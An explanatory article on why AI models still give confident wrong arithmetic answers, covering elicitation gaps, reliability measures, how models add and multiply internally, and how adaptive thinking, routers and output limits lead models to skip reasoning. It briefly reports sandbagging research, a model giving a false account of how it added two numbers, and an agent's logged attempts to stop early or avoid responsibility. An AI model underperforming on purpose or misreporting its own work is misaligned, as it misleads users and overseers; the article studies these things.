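# Why AI models with tools and reasoning still give invented answers, and how to measure their reliability

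## Ability, elicitation and reliability

Large language models, the computer programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer a question by continuing its text. They often get long multiplication and other exact work wrong when they answer immediately, so developers train them to write out their working first and connect them to outside software, such as a calculator. A model with both options still sometimes uses neither and gives a false answer, worded as confidently as a true one. Testers therefore need to find out both what the model can do at its best and how often it succeeds when people use it.

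### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This picking, called sampling, normally involves chance, so a token with a probability of 0.2 is picked about one time in five. Every later token depends on the ones already chosen, so one different pick near the start can change the rest of the reply. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

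A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should match exactly, but often they don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers hold these numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size, which varies with traffic, can change the order in which the machine adds. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference is enough to change which one is chosen. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that success could vary a great deal between repeated runs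 of the same system on the same task, even at temperature 0.

Reasoning tokens, also called "thinking" or "chain of thought", are text that a model writes to work through a problem before answering. The model generates them by the same process as its answer, and developers often hide them from the user. When a model writes reasoning tokens, its answer depends on them as well as on the question.

A tool call is also text, written in an agreed format that names a tool and its input. The model cannot run a calculator itself, so software around it reads the request, runs the calculator and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This software, called the harness, also supplies the model's instructions, settings and conversation history. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and notes that anyone who tests an agent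 (a model that acts through tools over a series of steps) is testing the model and the harness together. Anthropic uses a separate term, "evaluation harness", for the software that runs and grades the tests. Usage is less consistent elsewhere, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out.

The harness can lower a model's score substantially. When METR (2024) ran the same model in several harnesses, it scored noticeably lower in two open-source ones, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, than in the simplest of METR's own.

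### Three routes to one product

Take a multiplication: 4,738 × 6,291 = 29,806,758. A model can produce its answer by any of three routes.

On the direct route, the model writes only the eight-digit answer. On the reasoning route, it first writes some working, such as 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000 and 4,738 × 291 = 1,378,758, and then adds the two results. On the tool route, it writes a request to multiply the numbers, the harness returns 29,806,758, and the model copies that into its reply. The user may see the same eight digits in all three cases. The transcript, which is the full record of a run with its reasoning and tool calls, shows which route the model took, but most users never see one.

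Sampling can vary the route as well as the wording. A reply may open with the start of a tool call, with the first words of some working, or with a digit of the answer, and if each opening has some probability then each will turn up in some share of runs. The harness and the settings shift these shares, and a harness with no calculator in it removes the tool route altogether. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

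P(correct) = Σ P(route) × P(correct | route)

To get the overall chance of a correct answer, we multiply the chance that the model takes each route by the chance that an answer produced that way is correct, then add the results. Each run must count under exactly one route, so a run in which the model reasons and then calls the calculator counts as a tool run.

The numbers below are invented, and describe no real model. They suppose 100,000 runs of the same multiplication.

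| Route | Share of runs | Accuracy on that route | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 95% | 99.9% | 94,905 | 95 |
| Reasoning | 4% | 97% | 3,880 | 120 |
| Direct | 1% | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| All | 100% | 98.8% | 98,835 | 1,165 |

The model is right 98.8% of the time. It answers directly, without the calculator, in 1% of the runs, and these runs produce 950 of the 1,165 errors, or about 82%. Making the tool route perfect would remove 95 errors. Getting the model to use the calculator in the 1,000 direct runs would remove 949, if the calculator worked as well there as in the other runs. It might not, since whatever kept the model from using the calculator, such as a connection fault, might also disrupt the call.

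Suppose someone demonstrates the model once. It will get the product right 98.8% of the time. A much worse model, with the same accuracy on each route, might answer directly in half its runs and use the calculator in the other half. It would be right about 52% of the time, so it too would probably pass the demonstration. One correct answer is therefore less than twice as likely from the better model as from the worse one. If the audience can read the transcript and sees a calculator call, they learn that the model can use the calculator, but almost nothing about how often it does.

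A slightly longer trial is not much better. Twenty runs of the model in the table would all be correct about 79% of the time, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of observing at least one direct answer.

### What the two figures measure

Capability is what a model can do under the conditions in which it performs best. For the single multiplication in our example, which uses invented numbers, capability is 99.9%, the model's accuracy with the calculator. Reliability is how consistently a model succeeds on a task in actual use, which is 98.8% in the same example. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, settings, training and retries to bring out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model can do and what it does in a given test or use.

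The size of the gap depends on the test as much as on the model. In the everyday use that the table describes, the gap is about one percentage point. If a tester took away the calculator and switched off reasoning, the same model would have to take the direct route on every run. The tester would then measure 5%, a gap of nearly 95 points.

Developers use the two figures at different stages. Anthropic describes test suites that start out hard and answer "Can we do this at all?", then answer "Can we still do this reliably?" once the system passes nearly everything. The usual statistic for ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the usual one for reliability is pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

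Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, they divide it into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which means limiting the harm when something fails. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability. In their tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

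Their measure of consistent outcomes treats reliability as so independent of ability that a model can score well by being consistently wrong. A model with success rate p on a task scores (2p − 1)² for that task. If it always answered the multiplication directly, and was right 5% of the time, it would score 0.81 out of 1. That consistency is useful to know about, but a user who wants the product of two numbers also needs to know the success rate.

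### Four reasons for a missing answer

If a model gives the wrong product, 29,814,758, but gets it right once told to use the calculator, there is an elicitation gap. If it still fails with a working calculator, room to reason, clear instructions and some further training, it probably lacks the ability. If it replies that it does not do calculations, it has refused. If it can find the product but gives a false one because a poor test score serves some goal, it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

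Ability and elicitation are harder to separate than the example suggests. The most detailed attempt to separate them comes from METR's (2024) guidelines, which sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Spurious" failures have a simple fix that works on almost any task, such as repairing a bug that cuts off the instructions. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, for example when the model misunderstands a tricky technical idea. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for the task at hand, but it may hurt performance on other tasks.

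Mental arithmetic appears on METR's lists twice. Trouble with it is a real failure when the model has no alternative, but attempting it when the model could have written code is a tradeoff, as is guessing at a fact the model could have looked up. The same wrong product can therefore count as a limit of the model in one harness and a poor choice of method in another. METR does not call the poor choice spurious, which makes sense because an instruction to use the calculator for every number would fix 4,738 × 6,291 but would also make the model use it for 2 × 3.

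METR says these categories are informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment. It warns that its method will overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly classify failures as spurious, and may underestimate the model if they mistake fixable failures for real ones.

Refusals count as spurious failures under this scheme, since a small amount of training is likely to remove them. An evaluator measuring a model's capability therefore fixes the refusal and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. For a user who wanted the result, a refusal is still a failure, but the user knows they have no answer. A confabulation, meaning a false statement made as if it were known or worked out, gives the user no sign that the task has failed.

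Sandbagging differs from all of these because the poor performance is deliberate. A skipped calculator call need not be, but the two can look alike from outside. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden performance either, but further training worked much more consistently.

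A finding that a model lacks an ability is always provisional. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly found abilities in models that earlier testing had missed, sometimes long after release. To test elicitation methods, the researchers trained models with a hidden ability that only a password would unlock, so they knew what there was to find. Nobody knows this about an ordinary model.

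### Where "elicitation gap" comes from

METR was using the phrase by March 2024, in documents on testing models for dangerous autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out harmful tasks without human help. The worry was that a developer would declare a model safe after it scored low on a test, and that someone else would then get much better performance from it with better prompts or tools.

METR tried to measure the gap by running versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and questions that needed a web search. The base model, trained only to continue text, succeeded on 5%. A version that OpenAI had post-trained (trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant) succeeded on 30% in the same simple harness. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the system generate eight possible actions at each step and keep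 the one that a second model rated highest. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the 5% is probably too low and the gain from post-training probably overstated. The models also date from 2023, so these figures don't show how large the gap is in current models.

Later definitions stay close to METR's, in which the score should represent what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. It lists techniques such as writing better prompts, providing tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques helped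 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the amount of enhancement at what a motivated bad actor would carry out.

It is unclear when evaluators should stop trying to improve a model's score. METR suggests in its protocol that they ask whether another team could quickly and predictably do better. Google DeepMind says there is no clear boundary, because some way of improving the score will always remain.

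The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods good enough to minimise "under-elicitation", according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Those methods have to match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These two standards give different figures for a model that skips its calculator in one run out of a hundred, and evaluators disagree about which to report.

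By 2026 the term was used for the research literature as well as for single models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, credit METR, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, with documenting the gap in individual models. They add a "publication elicitation gap" between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reader today would assume it was about. They also say METR has shown that elicitation makes much more difference than the choice of model version. METR's March 2024 measurements show a smaller effect. The gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and the gain from METR's own additions was much smaller.

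Of the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on or off. When a paper omits this, a reader who finds a low arithmetic score cannot tell whether the model reasoned through the problems and still failed or had reasoning switched off.

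## How a model answers arithmetic without working it out

A model that answers directly can do little calculation before it writes each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send the text through a fixed stack of layers and produce one token at the end of each pass. Some parts of a layer, called attention heads, bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Other parts, called multilayer perceptrons, transform the information at each token. A long multiplication gets no more layers per token than a short one. The model also writes the leftmost digits first, whereas a person working on paper starts from the units because carries move to the left. Before the model can start writing a product such as 29,806,758, it needs a good estimate of the whole number.

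### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that a person can match to a description, and tracked which ones strengthened which others.

The calculation ran along two pathways at once. On the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they determine the answer, since 95 is the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

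The second pathway works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and the model uses it even in text that doesn't state a sum. The same 6-and-9 feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 was due to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959, so its year is 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 and 9, the last digit of the year changed from 5 to 8. This is good evidence that the feature does some of the adding, rather than just being active while it happens.

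The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the features that produced 95 were the same as before. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately, as training adjusts the network until its answers are right. The model confabulated its method even though its answer was correct, so a correct answer is not evidence that a model has described its method truthfully.

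The tracing is limited because it follows the steps in a "replacement model". *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that this model replaces the multilayer perceptrons with more readable components that only approximate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of the arithmetic in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by combining the helices for the two numbers into one for the sum. A point's height on the helix can stand for a number's rough size, and its angle can stand for anything that repeats as one counts, such as the last digit. In both accounts, then, the model can represent a number's size and its last digit.

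### Wrong answers that look right

If a model estimates the size of an answer separately from its last digit, its wrong answers should be close to the correct ones. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found this in *Close enough?*, where they gave small open models 16,991 multiplications and room for only a few tokens of answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%.

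When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern, so it may be particular to Qwen.

The wrong product in the earlier example, 29,814,758, follows the same pattern. It differs from the true product, 29,806,758, by 8,000, or about 0.03%. A user who checked it by rounding the two factors, or by multiplying their last digits, would accept it. Only the fourth and fifth of its eight digits are wrong, and the middle digits of a product are the hardest to calculate.

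### The middle digits of a product

To find any digit of a product, we multiply every pair of digits that belongs in that column, add the results, and add the carry from the column to its right. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, call the total a running sum. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units as 0, and rₖ₋₁ is the incoming carry, then

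running sum in column k = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all pairs with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

The last digit of the running sum is the digit to write, and the rest is the next carry. For 4,738 × 6,291 this gives:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 8×1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 8×9 + 3×1 | 0 | 75 | 5 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 8×2 + 3×9 + 7×1 | 7 | 57 | 7 | 5 |
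| Thousands | 8×6 + 3×2 + 7×9 + 4×1 | 5 | 126 | 6 | 12 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 + 7×2 + 4×9 | 12 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×6 + 4×2 | 8 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 5 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| Ten millions | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The units digit of the answer needs one product of two digits, while the thousands digit needs four, plus a carry that depends on six others. The thousands digit therefore has long-range dependencies, meaning that the right token depends on many tokens further back in the text and on results the model must have computed from them along the way.

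Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit multiplication. The models wrote the product units first, an order that suits the school method. With ordinary training, on problems and answers alone, a two-layer model got fewer than 1% of products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four in between. A twelve-layer model did no better.

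To see what was missing, the researchers changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failing model, some digits of the problem had too little influence on the middle digits of the product. When the researchers tried to read the running sum from this model's internal activity, they were much less accurate than with a model that had learned to multiply.

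The successful model had the same two-layer design but was trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. Its training examples at first included the full written working. The researchers then removed a few tokens of the working at each stage until only the problem and the answer remained, and the model got 100% of products right. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer fetched the ones needed for each digit of the answer. In another experiment, the researchers kept the ordinary examples but also trained the model to predict the running sum at every digit, which raised accuracy from under 1% to 99%.

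So two layers are enough for the task, and the failure came from the training. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial models, since the models in this study were tiny and learned only multiplication. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% after ordinary training.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis. It argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough for multiplication. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help a language model, which receives numbers as a line of text.

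### Misplaced digits and missed carries

Addition should be much easier, because each column has only two digits and a carry of at most 1. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on adding pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, though it sometimes failed to run any. The prompt asked for just the answer, but a reasoning model can still write hidden reasoning tokens first, so some of the errors may come from that reasoning rather than from answering directly.

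Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

The first is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but if the first number is shifted one place to the left, the result begins 5679. The likely cause is the way models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the last token is shorter than the others. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that every token had three digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to split numbers the same way, were most often off by three places. The Gemini models, which seem to use one token per digit, were usually off by one.

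However, models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep track of digit positions, and that mixing token lengths removes some of that benefit.

The second kind of mistake is a close carry error, in which a model confuses a column that adds up to 10, and so must carry a 1, with one that adds up to 9. In 11 + 19 the units make 10, so a model that misses the carry writes an answer in the twenties. In 10 + 19 they make 9, and a model that carries anyway writes an answer in the thirties. A system that only estimates what the lower digits add up to would go wrong in just these borderline cases. Bolton and colleagues tested whether a model of this kind of estimation, developed for addition, would also predict multiplication errors, and it fitted worse than a flat line. Accuracy still fell as the number of carries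 rose, but in multiplication many partial products feed into each carry.

Bie and colleagues describe close carry errors in addition with a simple formula. Suppose the model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened at the others. The chance of getting all n of them right is then

P(all correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2% and there are 10 close carries, this is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. About a fifth of the columns in a random addition are close carries, so a sum with 10 of them adds numbers of roughly 50 digits. A model that handles each close carry correctly 98% of the time would get nearly one in five such sums wrong, even if it made no other kind of mistake. At 100 digits, with about 20 close carries, the chance of a correct answer falls to 67%.

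The formula predicts where errors fall as well as how many there are. To test this, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries, chose p to match each model's overall error rate, and checked where the first error occurred. Gemma 3 27B fitted the prediction well. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, so their errors were not fully independent. The formula also leaves out misalignment, which can make a model less accurate at one length than at a slightly longer one.

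### Why written working helps

Bai and colleagues' failing models lacked a running sum. A model that writes out its working can put that sum in the text. Once it has written 4,738 × 291 = 1,378,758, attention can bring that number to any later token, so the model doesn't have to compute it again. Each token of working also gets its own pass through the layers, so the model can do more computation on a longer problem. It can also divide the problem into steps that it would get right even without written working, such as 8 × 9.

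This works only if the steps come before the answer. Claude had already written 95 when it explained that it had carried the 1, so the explanation cannot have helped it find the sum.

Written steps can go wrong too. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that the model still has to get each intermediate calculation right. If a multiplication takes 30 steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, all of them are right about 97% of the time, though the model may notice a slip and correct it.

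A model can also fail when a single written step requires too much calculation. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that learned to split a problem such as 983 × 43 into 900 × 40, 900 × 3, 80 × 40 and so on. In the traces inspected, it got these products right, including the zeros. The format then required it to add all the products, as many as nine, in a single step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. It could add two numbers almost perfectly, so writing a subtotal after each addition might have helped.

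### Scores in 2026

The best models of 2026 are very good at multiplication when given room to reason. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test of seven products of up to nine digits, each tried five times. No model had solved the nine-digit product in May 2025, but that run's answer key contained a rounding error, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

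In April, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reported that leading models stayed above 50% up to eight-digit multiplication and that every model failed at 15 digits. By November, some models could multiply longer numbers. *Sketchpad* (2026) gave models 20 problems at each length, with reasoning set to high. The table shows how many they got exactly right with the longest numbers.

| Model (November 2026) | Products of 20-digit numbers | Sums of 1,000-digit numbers |
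| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20/20 | 19/20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20/20 | 9/20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20/20 | 2/20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 7/20 | 0/20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3/20 | 0/20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2/20 | 0/20 |

All seven models got every 10-digit sum right, so the failures at 1,000 digits came from length alone. These failures also suggest that the models were not using a calculator program, which would have been as exact at 1,000 digits as at 10. Each length had only 20 problems, so a model with a perfect score could still make occasional errors. The scores also don't establish any model's zero-error horizon, which is the length up to which it makes no mistakes.

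Scores vary much more when models answer directly. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, an account of Bai and colleagues' work for general readers, reports that even the best systems fail at four-digit multiplication. That was out of date by July 2026, when Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda published *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, which tested 13 models on 1,000 such problems. They switched reasoning off, showed the models ten solved examples and told them to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. The researchers warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they could not control how each provider ran its model or force every model to begin with its answer.

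The lowest of the 13 scores was 31.5%, so the 5% accuracy assumed for the direct route in the earlier example is too low for four-digit numbers. If we use Claude Opus 4.6's score instead and keep the rest of the example the same, the 1% of runs in which the model answers directly produce 343 of the 558 errors, or 61%. With GPT-5.5's score, they produce 15 of the 230 errors, or about 7%.

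## How reasoning gets skipped

Baherwani and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to measure how well models multiply without it. Reasoning is usually available in ordinary use, but a model can still answer without producing any reasoning tokens first. Sometimes its training or settings cause it to answer immediately. In other cases, the software around the model sends the question to a faster model, stops the output too early, or deletes reasoning from earlier in the conversation.

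### Adaptive thinking

With Anthropic's older reasoning models, the developer set a fixed thinking budget in tokens, and the model began its reply with a thinking block, which held its reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6. In this mode, the model determines on each request whether to reason first and for how long. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a simple factual question might get a direct reply, while a multistep maths problem triggers deeper reasoning. The model may skip reasoning it needs when a question looks simpler than it is. "What is 4,738 × 6,291?" is about as short as "What is the capital of France?", and a model that treats the two alike will write the digits of the product without reasoning first.

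Developers influence this choice mainly through the effort setting, which has five levels on most recent Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The chosen level is added to the model's prompt, so it works more like an instruction than a switch. At low effort the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at medium it might skip thinking on simple queries. At high it thinks on "most requests that benefit from it". Anthropic says no level guarantees thinking on every request.

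Amazon, which sells access to the same models, has made stronger promises to its customers. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* says in a table that Claude "always" thinks at high effort, although the text above the table says "almost always". A newer edition of the page still says that Claude always thinks at max effort, for models up to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's weaker promise is safer to rely on because Anthropic makes the models.

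Settings can also mislead users about how much a model reasons. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, cannot turn thinking off on Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. Thinking is therefore always available, but the model still determines how much to do at each step.

Models are most likely to skip reasoning in long agent sessions. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug sends one message, but the harness may send the model dozens of requests, one after each tool call. The model usually does most of its reasoning on the first request. Anthropic warns that the model can skip reasoning on later requests that only process tool results, even at the xhigh and max effort settings, and that thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer.

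Often this does no harm, since a message that a file has been saved needs little thought. But a tool result can also be the hardest thing in the session, such as a test that fails for a reason nobody expected. Even a small risk at each step adds up. If a task takes 40 requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of skipping reasoning that it needed, the chance of at least one such skip is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. (The 1% is invented; Anthropic publishes no rate.)

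The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model reasons. Adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message encourages thinking, and "Answer directly without deliberating." discourages it, though the second phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5. If Claude thinks too often, Anthropic suggests that developers add a standing instruction that ends "When in doubt, respond directly." A company that adds this line to save money makes Claude more likely to skip reasoning for all its users, who normally can't see it.

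The effort setting affects tool use as well as reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* explains that lower levels also lead to fewer tool calls, and that in long agent prompts Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. Lowering effort can therefore make a model less likely both to reason and to use tools, leaving it to answer directly. For the same reason, comparing low effort with high effort doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

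### Empty thinking blocks

On many Claude models, the default display setting leaves thinking blocks empty even when the model has reasoned, and Anthropic still bills for that reasoning. When Claude skips thinking, the reply contains no thinking block at all. The count of reasoning tokens on the bill shows which happened.

An empty block did mean missing reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. In the notes published with the model, DeepSeek warned that on some queries R1 wrote only a blank line between the tags, and that this could make its answers worse. It advised developers to force every reply to begin with the opening tag and a line break.

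Once the software has written the opening tag, the model starts its reply inside the reasoning section instead of with a direct answer. It can still close that section immediately, so the fix makes reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Training a model to skip

Reasoning tokens cost money and time, so developers have a motive to train models to use fewer of them. A simple calculation shows how this can lower the rate of thinking. Suppose that training gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts a cost c whenever the model reasons first. If the model is right with probability p₁ when it reasons and p₀ when it doesn't, it earns more by skipping whenever

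p₀ > p₁ − c

Suppose training awards one point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.05 points for reasoning. If a model gets a type of question right 99% of the time with reasoning and 95% without, it earns an average of 0.94 points when it reasons and 0.95 when it doesn't. Training therefore pushes the model to skip reasoning on these questions, which raises its error rate from 1% to 5% even though the training has worked as designed.

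Skipping reasoning does not have to lower accuracy overall, because long reasoning can go wrong. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model with a reward that favoured skipping where accuracy would not suffer much. On three sets of maths problems, its replies became 53% shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4%. The accuracy figure is also an average, so accuracy may have fallen on some kinds of problem.

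The balance can also be hard to control. In *Thinkless* (2025), Fang, Ma and Wang had a model begin each reply with a token that selected either a short answer or long reasoning. With a standard training method, the model came to choose mostly one of the two. Their modified method avoided this and cut the use of long reasoning by 50% to 90% on several maths benchmarks.

These were small research models. Anthropic's guides to adaptive thinking don't describe the training behind it, so it is unclear whether this kind of reward explains when Claude skips reasoning.

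### Routers

A company can also leave the choice to a separate program. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, smaller "mini" versions of the models answered instead.

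OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two depend partly on users noticing a bad answer. A multiplication result that is wrong only in its middle digits would probably not make anyone switch.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model got 55% right without web access, the fast model 46% and the mini reasoning model 22%. But the mini model had the lowest rate of invented answers, and OpenAI says it is much better than its predecessor at declining to answer. A router's choice of model therefore affects how many facts the system can recall and how often it guesses, as well as whether it reasons.

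The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the router had been out of service for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He did not say how many questions were affected. The reasoning model was as capable as before, but many people who judged GPT-5 that day may have been judging the fast model.

Claude Code has a narrower kind of routing. Safety classifiers check requests to some models, and an older model may answer those flagged for cybersecurity or biology. The session's effort level carries over to the older model. For example, if a session on Opus 5.5 at its default of medium falls back to Opus 4.8, the user sees a notice in the main conversation that the model has changed, but Opus 4.8 runs at medium, one level below its own default of high.

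### Output limits

Reasoning and answer share a cap on output tokens, which the developer sets for each request. If the reasoning uses all or most of the cap, the reply can stop before the answer or partway through it. This is most likely on hard questions, which need the longest reasoning. Anthropic warns that a cap chosen for replies without thinking is often too small for replies with it.

A cut-off reply is at least easy to detect, because the API (the interface programs use to access the model) reports that the reply hit the limit. Anthropic suggests either raising the limit or lowering the effort setting so that the model thinks less. Lowering the effort costs less, but the model may then give a complete reply without the reasoning needed to support it, which is harder to notice.

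### The complaints about Claude Code

From February to April 2026, several of these problems occurred together in Claude Code. Programmers complained that it had become careless, and some had kept detailed logs. TechRadar identified one of the best-known critics as Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD. She filed a public complaint on 2 April, according to the blog VibeCodeHQ, which names Ben Vanik as her collaborator.

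Vanik published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote it from logs of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. The logs contained 17,871 thinking blocks and 234,760 tool calls. Claude Code stopped showing its reasoning during March, so the analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from the length of a "signature" attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both the reasoning and the signature were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971.

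By this estimate, the median thinking block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. Claude also read fewer files for each edit, averaging 6.6 up to 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. According to the analysis, reduced thinking caused the decline in quality, and the decline was closely linked to the hiding of the reasoning.

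Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed that link on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model thought. He suggested that the analysis had gone wrong because the reasoning was missing from the stored logs. But he also said that two other changes would have affected the depth of thinking. Adaptive thinking had become the default on 9 February, and medium effort had become the default on 3 March.

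Vanik's figures support Cherny's point about the display. The estimated median length of reasoning was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all reasoning was still visible, and about 600 after 12 March, when none was visible. Cherny's point about the logs is weaker, because the analysis used the signatures to account for hidden text. If the estimates are right, most of the fall came before the change to medium effort, so adaptive thinking is the more likely of the two causes Cherny gave.

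The logs aren't enough to establish even that, because Vanik's work was also changing. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The steepest fall in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, came between the last week of January and the first full week of February, before adaptive thinking arrived (though the January figure covers only three days). A script counted 173 attempts by Claude to stop early or avoid responsibility after 8 March and none before, but Vanik seems to have written the script only after the behaviour began.

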